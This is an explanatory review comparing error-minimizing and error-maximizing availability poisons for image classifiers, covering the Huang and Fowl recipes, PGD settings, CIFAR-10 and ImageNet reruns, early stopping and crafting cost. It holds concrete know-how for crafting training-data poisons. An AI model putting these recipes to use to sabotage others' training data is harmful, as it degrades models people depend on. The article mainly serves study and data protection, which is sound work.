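# Error-maximizing and error-minimizing availability poisons compared

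## The two kinds of poison and how each is made

An availability poison is a small change to the images in a training set that makes a network trained on them do badly on unaltered images, sometimes no better than guessing. The altered images look normal to a person and keep their correct labels, and the network can fit them almost perfectly.

An availability poison acts during training and lowers the model's accuracy on all ordinary inputs. It differs from two better-known attacks on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image perturbed to make an already trained model misclassify it. A backdoor attack hides a trigger in the training data, and the resulting model works normally unless an input contains the trigger.

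The two main methods, both from 2021, have opposite effects on a model's loss. Error-minimizing poisons add noise that lowers the loss on each training image, while error-maximizing poisons add noise that raises it, which makes each image an adversarial example that is put into the training set under its true label. Both methods ruin training, but the two papers that introduced them ranked their effectiveness in opposite order.

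Much of this work aims to protect data. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, had in mind someone who posts a selfie and does not want a company to train on it. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, imagined a social media company that wants to make its users' photos useless to scrapers. The "attacker" is therefore often the rightful owner of the images. Although the technique is the same, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, distinguish "unlearnable data" from availability poisoning mainly by its intent, which is protection rather than sabotage.

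### The setting

Fowl and colleagues call the two parties the poisoner and the victim. The poisoner holds the images and may change every pixel by at most ε, the budget. The budget is usually 8/255, which means the poisoner may raise or lower each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most eight. For an image $x_i$ with noise $\delta_i$, the limit is $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Huang and colleagues took this limit from earlier research on adversarial examples, where noise of that size is treated as invisible. After releasing the images, the poisoner cannot change the noise or interfere with training.

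The victim collects the images and trains a new network from random starting weights. The poisoner does not know the victim's architecture, initialization or training routine, so they must compute the noise on a stand-in network, the surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the victim model.

A poison is more successful the more it lowers clean test accuracy, the victim's accuracy on unmodified test images. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 classifies about 95% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

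The noise can be sample-wise or class-wise. Sample-wise noise gives each image its own pattern, so the poisoned image is $x_i + \delta_i$. Class-wise noise uses one pattern for all images of a class, so the poisoned image is $x_i + \delta_{y_i}$, where $y_i$ is the label. Poisoning the CIFAR-10 training set takes 50,000 patterns with sample-wise noise and ten with class-wise noise.

The poisoner usually alters the whole training set. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) treats this as a defining assumption of existing availability attacks, in contrast to "indiscriminate" poisoning, where the attacker may also add new samples or use unrestricted noise. Huang and colleagues assumed that the data owner controls only some of the images in the victim's training set, though their main experiments still poison all of them.

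### An objective that neither recipe solves

What the poisoner wants is easy to write down:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x),\,y)\big]
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives the right label a high probability, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary images. The constraint on the right describes the victim, who picks weights θ that fit the poisoned images as well as possible. On the left, the poisoner picks the noise so that those weights do badly on clean images. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, present this two-level problem as the common aim of all methods in the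 field.

The poisoner can solve this problem for simple models such as support vector machines and logistic regression, because their training problems are convex and the poisoner can work out exactly how the solution changes with the data. There is no such formula for a deep network, whose final weights result from a long series of small updates that each depend on the noise. To improve the noise by a single gradient step, the poisoner would have to unroll the entire training run and differentiate through it, then do the same for the next step. Fowl and colleagues mention an earlier workaround that replaced the full run with a few descent steps, but the researchers who proposed it found that it did not work on deep networks.

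Both 2021 recipes therefore replace the test loss with the surrogate's loss on the training images, which the poisoner can compute directly. Neither formula includes clean test images, so there is no mathematical guarantee that a victim will generalize badly, and the evidence for each recipe is experimental.

### One gradient step, two signs

The tool in both cases is projected gradient descent (PGD). The poisoner computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. Then every pixel moves by a small fixed amount α in the chosen direction. If the total change to a pixel exceeds ε, the poisoner clips it back. An error-maximizing step is

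$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(t)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

and an error-minimizing step is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(t)} - \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(t)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the clipping. The only difference is the plus or minus. Take a photo of a dog. After enough steps with the plus sign the surrogate no longer classifies it as a dog, and after enough steps with the minus sign the surrogate is surer of "dog" than it was of the original photo. In both cases the poisoner files the result under "dog".

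The number after "PGD" is the number of steps, so PGD-250 takes 250 steps. Huang and colleagues set α to ε/10 in their experiments, so a pixel that moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit at the tenth step and stays there.

### The error-minimizing recipe

Huang and colleagues train the surrogate and make the noise at the same time. The formula has two minimizations of the same quantity, which is why the method also goes by "min-min":

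$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as surrogate, the procedure goes like this:

1. Train the surrogate for M = 10 weight updates, each on a batch of images that carry the current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate still and go through the whole training set, taking T = 20 loss-lowering PGD steps on each image.
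3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the noisy images. If it is below λ = 0.01, stop and release the images. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Both minimizations lower the same loss, and Huang and colleagues note that M, the number of weight updates, must be small for the noise to be effective. This is probably because a surrogate with more training would lower the loss by learning what dogs and ships look like, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce. After only a few updates, most of the information that identifies the class has to come from the noise.

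The proposed explanation for the effect on the victim model is that training is driven by error. An image whose loss is already close to zero produces almost no gradient, so the network behaves as if there were nothing left to learn from it.

The class-wise version follows the same loop with settings that need less computation. The poisoner keeps one pattern per class and updates it with a single PGD step for each image of that class, so the pattern accumulates over many images. Taking one step per image keeps the pattern from fitting any image too closely. The poisoner needs only a fifth of the training data to make the patterns, then adds them to all of it. The loop stops at the looser threshold of λ = 0.1.

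### The error-maximizing recipe

Fowl and colleagues separate the two jobs. They first train a surrogate on clean CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and freeze its weights, $\theta^*$. After that only the images change:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i)$$

This is the standard attack on a trained model, applied to the training set. They take 250 PGD steps per image and apply data augmentation (random alterations that victims commonly use in training) while crafting the noise, presumably so that the noise survives the victim's own augmentation. The surrogate is not updated during crafting, and each image's noise is independent of every other image's, so a poisoner can process a large dataset in chunks or treat new photos as they arrive.

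The formula above gives the untargeted version, which pushes each image towards any wrong class. The class-targeted version names the destination:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(y_i))$$

Here g is a permutation that maps every label to a different one. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues used the g that shifts each label number by three, so they perturbed every cat image towards "frog" and every frog image towards "truck". The released dataset keeps the correct labels, so the victim receives cat images with frog-like noise under the label "cat".

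They introduced this version because the untargeted attack's results depend on the random noise it starts from, and because on datasets with many classes it can push most images into a few wrong classes. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the resulting noise predicts the label poorly and that the victim model doesn't learn to use it.

Their explanation of why the poison works relies on non-robust features, patterns that help classify natural images but that a very small perturbation can alter. Crafting a poison also differs from adversarial training, a defence in which the victim perturbs the images again at every training step to raise the current model's loss.

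### What separates the two families

The class-targeted formula is a minimization, and its PGD step has a minus sign, as in the error-minimizing formula. But it lowers the loss on a wrong class, which makes it error-maximizing. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, count it as error-maximizing because lowering the loss on a wrong label amounts to raising the classification error. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) instead introduces the same method as an extension of error minimization, with a fixed surrogate and target labels. Both descriptions are accurate. The sign of the step doesn't identify the family unless one also knows which label the step refers to.

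Besides the direction of the loss, the two original methods also differ in how much the surrogate has trained and on what data. Zhang and colleagues write the families as max-min and min-min, which makes the direction look like the only difference. In their max-min formula, the surrogate trains on the perturbed images, whereas Fowl and colleagues' surrogate finishes training before any images are perturbed.

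Whether the noise raises or lowers the loss is independent of whether the surrogate model is already trained or trains alongside the noise, and other methods mix these choices. Hypocritical perturbations, a 2021 method by Tao and colleagues, lower the loss on the true label against a surrogate that is already trained. *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) raises the loss of a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, while the model trains alongside the noise.

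| | Surrogate trains alongside the noise | Surrogate trains first, then stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise lowers the loss | Huang and colleagues | Hypocritical perturbations |
| Noise raises the loss | Zhao and colleagues (image generation) | Fowl and colleagues |

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) provides the best evidence that the surrogate's training affects the noise. Liu, Zhao and Larson sorted twelve poisoning methods by surrogate and found that barely trained surrogates produced smooth, blotchy noise with strong colour differences, while fully trained ones produced fine-grained noise. They then took surrogates from several points between the first and sixtieth epochs of training and made noise with each, both by minimizing the loss and by maximizing it. In both cases, the noise became finer as the surrogate's training progressed. The experiment doesn't establish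 how much damage the noise does, but it shows that a reader who compared only the two founding recipes could easily attribute the noise's texture to the loss direction when it comes from the surrogate.

The terminology is also confusing. Huang and colleagues coined "unlearnable examples" for images with error-minimizing noise, but the whole field now uses the term, and Zhao and colleagues apply it to noise that raises the loss. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* lists availability attacks, perturbative availability poisons, generalization attacks and delusive attacks as synonyms. EM stands for error-minimizing, while error-maximizing poisons are usually called AP (adversarial poisoning) or TAP (targeted adversarial poisoning).

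Recent surveys group the two families together. Zhang and colleagues classify both as "error-based" methods, under the names E-Max and E-Min. They list these alongside distribution-based methods, which build a pattern without gradients or a surrogate, and representation-based methods, which move an image's internal features away from the original's or towards another image's. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into four groups and places both founding recipes in the same one, "error-based optimization".

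### What a fair comparison holds equal

Papers on data poisoning have a history of comparing attacks under different conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) re-ran backdoor and other poisoning attacks in a common framework and found that differences in experimental settings had a large effect on the results. One earlier comparison set an attack with a per-pixel noise limit against a rival that used a different measure of noise size. The benchmark *APBench* (2023) fixes the noise limits and training settings specifically for availability poisons.

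Comparing the two kinds of poison fairly requires giving them the same perturbation budget. Both founding papers used 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so their results there are comparable in this respect. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Huang and colleagues allowed 16/255 and poisoned a 100-class subset, while Fowl and colleagues stayed at 8/255 or below and poisoned all 1,000 classes.

The form of the noise also matters. Class-wise noise, which is the same for every image in a class, predicts the label by itself, whatever loss produced it. Huang and colleagues found that even random noise, applied class-wise, stops a network from generalizing in the later part of training. Random noise applied sample-wise does little, and a ResNet-18 trained on it still reached 90.5% accuracy in Fowl and colleagues' test. Comparing a class-wise poison from one family with a sample-wise poison from the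 other therefore mostly measures the effect of the form. Zhang and colleagues observe in *SoK* that error-maximizing noise tends to work better sample-wise, while error-minimizing noise often protects better class-wise.

A comparison of the two poisons should use the same surrogate architecture for both and, ideally, surrogates at the same stage of training. The second condition conflicts with the published methods, because Fowl and colleagues propose a frozen, fully trained surrogate, while Huang and colleagues propose a barely trained one. Testing the complete recipes is legitimate, but showing whether the loss direction is responsible for the outcome also requires the off-diagonal cells of the table.

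Fowl and colleagues use augmentation when crafting their poisons, but Huang and colleagues' published algorithm doesn't include it. Augmentation probably matters less than the other settings. When Fowl and colleagues left it out, in a variant with a different optimizer, the victim's accuracy rose only from 6.2% to 7.0%.

Victims should be trained on the same schedule when the two poisons are compared. Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 victims for 60 epochs with a smoothly falling learning rate, while Fowl and colleagues trained theirs for 100 epochs with three sudden drops. The schedule and the scoring rule are linked because accuracy can change a great deal during training. Under class-wise random noise, accuracy rises early and then collapses, and Huang and colleagues note that a victim who stops at around the fifteenth epoch avoids most of the harm. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues'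 training curves show the same pattern for other synthetic noise. Such a poison looks devastating if a paper reports final accuracy, measured at the end of training, but weak if it reports peak accuracy, the highest value reached. Peak accuracy is more realistic for a victim with a few hundred trustworthy clean images, who can watch for the peak and stop there. Final accuracy is more realistic for a victim without them, who can't tell when the peak has passed.

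## Damage at equal budgets on CIFAR-10

Error-minimizing noise did more damage in the first direct comparison. Huang and colleagues poisoned all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at a budget of 8/255 and trained a ResNet-18 on each poisoned version. With sample-wise error-minimizing noise, the network reached only 19.93% clean test accuracy. With sample-wise error-maximizing noise, it still learned to classify clean images, and Huang and colleagues concluded that such noise can't stop a deep network from learning.

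The result fitted their view that error drives training. On this view, noise that raises an image's loss would give the image more influence on training, which is the opposite of what a data owner wants.

Later the same year, Fowl and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same dataset, budget and victim architecture, and got the opposite ranking. Their error-maximizing poison reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25%, while error-minimizing noise reduced it to 19.85%, almost exactly the figure Huang and colleagues had published. Three older methods did less damage than either, leaving accuracy at 31%, 54% and 84%.

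Fowl and colleagues describe their result as an improvement by a factor of more than three. That ratio exaggerates the practical difference. A ResNet-18 trained on clean images scored 94.56% in their setup, so error-minimizing noise removed about 75 points of accuracy and error-maximizing noise about 88. A model at chance level, 10%, is already worthless, so a data owner gains little by pushing it down to 6%. (Accuracy can fall below chance because the network learns to attach one class's features to another class's label.)

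### From 20 steps to 250

Both groups made their error-maximizing noise with PGD against a trained ResNet-18. Huang and colleagues took 20 steps per image, while Fowl and colleagues took 250, which required much more computation. Fowl and colleagues also made the poison with fewer steps. The victim's accuracy was 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. Even the 50-step poison did more damage than error-minimizing noise did in their comparison. Accuracy also fell steadily as the steps increased on four other victim architectures. An attack that used a single large step left the ResNet-18 at 76.35%.

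Extra steps probably help because an effective poison is harder to make than an ordinary adversarial example. An adversarial example only has to make the attacked network misclassify it, which may take only a few steps, while a poison has to contain a pattern that a new network trained from random weights can learn across thousands of images and use to predict the label. Steps taken after the surrogate has misclassified an image continue to raise the loss and presumably strengthen that pattern.

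The augmentation that Fowl and colleagues used while crafting made too little difference to explain the disagreement, and the number of steps may not explain all of it either. Huang and colleagues used 20 steps, which is between the 1 and the 50 that Fowl and colleagues tested. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, later made error-maximizing poisons with 10 steps. Ordinary PGD left a ResNet-18 at 61.84% accuracy at the end of training, and MI-FGSM, a variant that carries momentum from one step to the next, left it at 25.27%. If 10 steps can do that much harm, the 20 that Huang and colleagues used should have done some visible harm.

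One remaining difference is that the ten-step poisons were class-targeted, while Huang and colleagues raised the loss on the true label. Untargeted poisons depend on the random noise they start from, and Fowl and colleagues found that some work much worse than others, so Huang and colleagues may have drawn a weak one. Comparing several 20-step untargeted poisons, each from a different random start, would test this explanation.

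### Which poison reached 6.25%

The 6.25% figure is for the untargeted poison, and the class-targeted poison reached 7.25% on the same ResNet-18. The gap is small and subject to a selection effect, because Fowl and colleagues say their untargeted figures come from one of their better-performing poisoned datasets.

Other settings favour the class-targeted version or show little difference. A VGG19, an older convolutional architecture, kept 10.98% accuracy under the untargeted poison and 7.03% under the class-targeted one. On the three remaining architectures, the two were within about a point of each other. When Fowl and colleagues halved the budget to 4/255, a ResNet-18 kept 40.14% accuracy under the untargeted poison and 23.79% under the class-targeted one. They recommend the class-targeted attack as more stable and more potent. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) includes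 the untargeted version of a related adversarial poison only on CIFAR-10, because generating it is unstable.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later mixed up the two versions, describing the 6.25% poison as a targeted 250-step attack. Only the untargeted dataset was available for download, so they built their own class-targeted copy from the published code and measured 8.15%, which they call slightly less effective than the original. The matching original figure is 7.25%, so their copy is about one point weaker, rather than the two points you get by comparing it with 6.25%.

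### Final accuracy and peak accuracy

All the figures from Fowl and colleagues describe the victim at the end of training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues asked what would happen if the victim stopped earlier. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and recorded both peak and final accuracy. Some of their results:

| Poison | Form of the noise | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
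|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | Sample-wise | 33.77 | 32.83 |
| Error-minimizing | Class-wise | 33.22 | 19.19 |
| Error-maximizing, PGD-10 | Sample-wise | 83.43 | 61.84 |
| Error-maximizing, PGD-100 | Sample-wise | 45.02 | 11.59 |
| Error-maximizing, PGD-250 | Sample-wise | 57.30 | 8.15 |
| Four random coloured squares | Class-wise | 24.51 | 11.45 |

PGD-250 leaves final accuracy about 25 points lower than sample-wise error-minimizing noise does, but peak accuracy about 24 points higher. Under PGD-250, the victim model first learns a fair amount about real images and then loses nearly all of it, so stopping after the eighth epoch gives seven times the accuracy of training to the end. Under sample-wise error-minimizing noise, stopping at peak accuracy gains less than one point.

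This partly reconciles the two founding papers. Huang and colleagues judged their noise over the whole training curve and stressed that it worked throughout. Fowl and colleagues reported results from the end of training, when error-maximizing noise is strongest.

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, found the same reversal in separate experiments. At the end of training, their ResNet-18 scored 10.09% with sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 7.19% with error-maximizing noise. Its highest accuracies during training were 40.80% and 62.03%, respectively. Error-minimizing noise also had the lower peak on all four of the other architectures they tested.

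Their peaks are higher than those of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues partly because they searched more widely. Each peak is the best of four training runs with different initial learning rates, from 0.1 to 0.0001. Very small learning rates gave much higher peaks on poisoned data. But training at the smallest rate didn't converge on clean data, so a victim unaware of the poison would have little reason to choose it.

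Error-maximizing noise was weak on two of the architectures even at the end of training. It left accuracy at 39.77% on a DenseNet-121, a densely connected convolutional network, and at 64.15% on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Error-minimizing noise left both at about 10%. The 39.77% is hard to reconcile with the 7.16% that Fowl and colleagues measured on the same architecture. Zhu and colleagues' DenseNet also reached 80.63% on class-wise random noise, which had cut their ResNet-18 to 11.02%, so something in their DenseNet setup probably weakens fine-grained noise in general.

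### What early stopping requires

Early stopping is a routine part of training. The victim measures accuracy on a validation set of held-out labelled images after every epoch and keeps the weights from the epoch with the highest accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call it a passive defence because a victim unaware of poisoning might do it anyway.

Early stopping only helps against an availability poison if the validation images are clean. A victim who scrapes everything from one source and holds back a tenth of it for validation will have a poisoned validation set. Zhu and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on sample-wise error-minimizing noise classified 99.99% of test images correctly when those images carried the same kind of noise, and 10.00% when they didn't. A victim who checks progress on poisoned images would see an almost perfect score and have no reason to go back to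 an earlier epoch.

*Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) tests early stopping directly. The victim's model scored 31.92% without early stopping and 35.80% with the best stopping rule when the validation set was fully poisoned. When half of the validation images were clean, most stopping rules gave 57.48%, still far below the 89.51% for a model trained on clean data. The test used only a more robust variant of error-minimizing noise, and the victims also used adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much accuracy early stopping would recover against PGD-250.

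With 500 clean validation images, an accuracy near 57% has a sampling error of about two percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the accuracy at the eighth epoch from the accuracy at the last.

Peak accuracy slightly overstates what a victim could achieve by stopping early, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test set. Early stopping makes PGD-250 much less destructive, but the victim in their experiment still ends up with 57% accuracy, where clean data would have given about 95%.

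### Fast learning and low peaks

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also looked for a way to predict a poison's peak. For each poison, they recorded the first epoch in which the victim's training loss fell below 0.5, a threshold they chose arbitrarily. Nearly 85% of the poisons reached this threshold by the tenth epoch, and those that reached it sooner tended to have lower peaks.

A plausible reason is that a network with random weights first learns whatever reduces its loss fastest. If the noise is easier to learn than the real image content, the network relies on it from the first epoch and learns little else. Noise that takes several epochs to learn gives the network time to learn real content first, so test accuracy rises until the network starts relying on the noise.

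This would fit how the two poisons are made. Error-minimizing noise comes from a barely trained surrogate, so it should suit a network in its first epochs. Error-maximizing noise comes from a fully trained one and may depend on features that a new network takes longer to develop. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because the 25 poisons differ in many ways besides how fast a network learns them.

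The victim's lowest peak accuracy, 24.51%, came from a poison that uses no surrogate and no optimization. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues divided the image into four squares, gave each a random colour shift within the budget, and added the same four squares to every image of a class. With 1,024 regions instead of four, one for each pixel, the peak rose to 66.58%, while final accuracy hardly changed, at 11.64%. Both patterns are class-wise, which gives them an advantage over sample-wise noise, and the researchers acknowledge that the coloured squares are slightly visible. But the two patterns have the same budget and form, so the comparison shows that the layout of the noise can change the peak accuracy by about 40 points while barely affecting the final accuracy.

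### Stronger attacks as poisons

The success of PGD-250 suggested that better adversarial attacks make better poisons. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this using transferability, the extent to which an attack made on one network also fools others. They trained four architectures on clean CIFAR-10 and counted how many poisoned images each misclassified.

On average, the four networks misclassified 91.70% of the PGD-250 images and 80.26% of the PGD-100 images, so PGD-250 was the more transferable attack. But it was the less effective poison by peak accuracy, which was 57.30% for PGD-250 and 45.02% for PGD-100.

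That pair is weaker evidence than it looks. PGD-250 still had the lower final accuracy, 8.15% against 11.59%. The two poisons also came from different surrogates, a ResNet-18 for PGD-250 and a larger ResNet-50 for PGD-100. Fowl and colleagues had found that switching from the ResNet-18 to the ResNet-50, with 250 steps for both, raised the victim's final accuracy from 6.25% to 9.71%. Changing the surrogate can therefore shift final accuracy by about as much as the two poisons differ.

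The momentum attacks can be compared more directly because they all used a ResNet-18 surrogate. Final accuracy was 25.27% with 10 steps, 14.58% with 100 and 12.36% with 250. Peak accuracy stayed between 69% and 72%, so the extra steps did not make the poison any harder to escape by stopping early.

The clearest counterexample to the rule is an attack that recolours the image and shifts its pixels slightly before adding PGD noise. It fooled the four networks 91.13% of the time, about as often as PGD-250, but a ResNet-18 trained on the result still reached 80.00% accuracy, even though this attack isn't bound by the 8/255 limit that applied to the others. Fowl and colleagues saw similar variation within that limit. Victims kept 48.40% accuracy when the attack used the Carlini-Wagner loss and 83.26% when it distorted the surrogate's internal features.

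An attack can probably fool a trained network with changes specific to each image, which give a new network nothing consistent to learn. Error-maximizing poisons therefore vary widely in strength, and a comparison that includes only one weak example, like Huang and colleagues', provides little evidence about such poisons in general.

### How far the reruns agree

Several groups have now measured both poisons on a ResNet-18 at 8/255 with ordinary training. The error-minimizing noise in this table is sample-wise.

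| Source | Error-minimizing, final (%) | Error-maximizing, final (%) | Error-minimizing, peak (%) | Error-maximizing, peak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 19.93 | Network still learned (PGD-20) | – | – |
| Fowl and colleagues | 19.85 | 6.25 | – | – |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2022) | 32.83 | 8.15 | 33.77 | 57.30 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10.09 | 7.19 | 40.80 | 62.03 |
| *Stable Unlearnable Example* | 13.20 | 22.51 | – | – |

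The final accuracy for error-minimizing noise ranges from 10% to 33%, even though the budget, dataset and victim architecture are the same in every row. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' published code but got an accuracy 13 points higher. Huang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs from a learning rate of 0.025, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained for 100 epochs from a rate of 0.1. This difference in training may explain the gap, or the noise may vary between runs of the recipe.

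Published error bars don't capture this variation between laboratories. Fowl and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.17 points on their 6.25%, far smaller than the differences between laboratories. A gap of a few points between two papers is therefore almost no evidence of which poison is stronger. Even the 13.6-point advantage of error-maximizing noise in Fowl and colleagues' comparison is smaller than the spread among the error-minimizing results.

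Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons across papers, because the victim's training is the same for both poisons. Four papers report final test accuracy for both, and in three of them it is lower with error-maximizing noise. The gap in those three ranges from 3 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size. In both papers that measured peak test accuracy, it was lower with error-minimizing noise, by 24 and 21 points.

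The exception on final accuracy is *Stable Unlearnable Example*, and it's unclear which poison that paper tested. It uses the name "targeted adversarial poisoning", which normally means the class-targeted method of Fowl and colleagues, but it cites a different 2021 paper by Fowl and others, whose method aligns the poison's gradients with an adversarial goal. In Fowl and colleagues' own comparison, the gradient-alignment poison left a ResNet-18 at 53.67% accuracy. The rerun's 22.51% is far from both that figure and 7.25%, so it doesn't show which method the researchers used.

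### Why the ImageNet figures don't help

The founding papers also report results on ImageNet, but these can't show which type of poison does more damage because the budgets and numbers of classes differ. With 100 classes at a budget of 16/255, Huang and colleagues' class-wise noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 2.70%, and their sample-wise noise reduced it to 12.20%. With 1,000 classes at 8/255, Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 1.45%.

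Random guessing scores 1% with 100 classes and 0.1% with 1,000. Fowl and colleagues' victim had the lower accuracy, but its 1.45% is more than fourteen times chance, while Huang and colleagues' class-wise victim scored less than three times chance. This does not show that error-minimizing noise is more damaging, because it had twice the budget. The amount of training data also differed. For the sample-wise test, Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of their 100-class subset, and even clean training reached just 60.42%.

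Fowl and colleagues' ImageNet results show how much the choice of target matters when there are many classes. Their untargeted poison, which reduced the victim model's accuracy to 6.25% on CIFAR-10, reduced it only to 36.63% on ImageNet.

*Stable Unlearnable Example* compares the two poisons on the same 100 ImageNet classes, both at 8/255. Accuracy fell to 1.26% with error-minimizing noise and 9.10% with the adversarial poison. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 1.60% and 13.75%. Here too, it is unclear which adversarial poison the researchers used.

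### The 2026 rerun

In the most recent comparison, error-minimizing noise did far more damage than error-maximizing noise. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, mainly studied a third kind of poison, which replaces the surrogate with a mathematical approximation of very wide neural networks. Earlier papers disagreed about whether this poison was stronger or weaker than error-maximizing noise, so Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a ResNet-50 on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Error-minimizing noise was the strongest of the eight, with a test accuracy of 30.76%, and error-maximizing noise was the weakest, at 76.56%.

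The 46-point gap is larger than any disagreement between the earlier reruns, but the setup also differs more. The victim was a pretrained network, so it had useful image features before training on any poisoned data. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained it for only 30 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.001 and without data augmentation. They obtained both poisons from another research group and describe the budgets only as the default or best settings, so the budgets may not have been 8/255.

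A low learning rate and a short schedule both limit how far the network moves from its starting point, much as early stopping does. Zhu and colleagues had found that small learning rates let a victim reach higher accuracy on poisoned data, and peak accuracy is higher under error-maximizing noise than under error-minimizing noise. The 2026 result is therefore closer to the peak-accuracy comparisons than to the final-accuracy ones, and it doesn't contradict what Fowl and colleagues measured on networks trained from random weights. Hapuarachchi and Xiong's victim combined pretrained weights with a low learning rate and a short schedule, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the weights and how much from the training settings.

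## Crafting cost and dependence on the surrogate model

A PGD step takes the same amount of compute whether it raises or lowers the loss, because the poisoner calculates the same gradient and only flips its sign. Any difference in compute between the two poisons therefore comes from how many steps each recipe takes, how often it repeats them and how long it trains the surrogate.

Huang and colleagues estimate that sample-wise error-minimizing noise for CIFAR-10 takes about 60% of the time needed to train a model normally, and class-wise noise about 10%. Fowl and colleagues give their cost in hours. A typical CIFAR-10 experiment, including training the surrogate, takes roughly six hours on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, or 24 GPU-hours. With a pretrained surrogate and a single restart, the cost falls by a factor of about eight, to three GPU-hours. (A restart repeats the whole attack from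 new random noise, so that the poisoner can keep the strongest result.)

### Counting passes over the data

The two papers use different units, so the pass counts here are rough estimates based on their published settings and appear in neither paper. One pass means computing a gradient once for every training image. An epoch of surrogate training takes one pass, and so does one PGD step on the whole training set.

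PGD-250 needs 40 passes to train the surrogate and 250 to craft the noise, or 290 in total. Each extra restart adds 250, so eight restarts would take 2,040 passes, about eight times the 250 needed with a pretrained surrogate and one restart. Fowl and colleagues' factor of eight therefore suggests that their typical runs used about eight restarts.

Sample-wise error-minimizing noise needs 20 passes per round. The ten weight updates in each round add less than 3% of a pass, because at a common batch size of 128 they cover only 1,280 of the 50,000 images. Huang and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 models for 60 epochs, so 60% of a training run is 36 passes, or just under two rounds. Class-wise noise comes to about six passes, because each round takes only one step on a fifth of the images.

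| Recipe | Estimated passes |
|---|---|
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 6 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 36 |
| Error-maximizing, PGD-250, one restart | 290 |
| Error-maximizing, PGD-250, eight restarts | 2,040 |

By this count, sample-wise error-minimizing noise takes about an eighth as much computation as PGD-250 with one restart. The 36 is the least certain number, because the loop runs until the surrogate's error falls below 1%, and the number of rounds this takes can vary. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* reports about 90 minutes for sample-wise noise and 15 minutes for class-wise noise on one RTX 3090, the same six-to-one ratio that Huang and colleagues found.

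### Timings on the same hardware

*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) adds stronger random cropping, colour changes and greyscale conversion to both error-minimizing and error-maximizing methods, to make the poisons also work on victims who train without labels. On one RTX 3090, crafting the CIFAR-10 poisons took 2.7 hours with the error-minimizing version and 2.2 hours with the error-maximizing version.

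The difference comes from their settings. The error-minimizing version runs for 60 rounds, each with one pass of surrogate training and five passes of PGD, or 360 passes in total. The error-maximizing version uses 40 epochs and 250 PGD steps, or 290 passes. Dividing the times by these counts gives about 27 seconds per pass for both. The error-minimizing version took longer only because Wang and colleagues ran it for a fixed 60 rounds, whereas Huang and colleagues stop as soon as the surrogate fits the noisy images.

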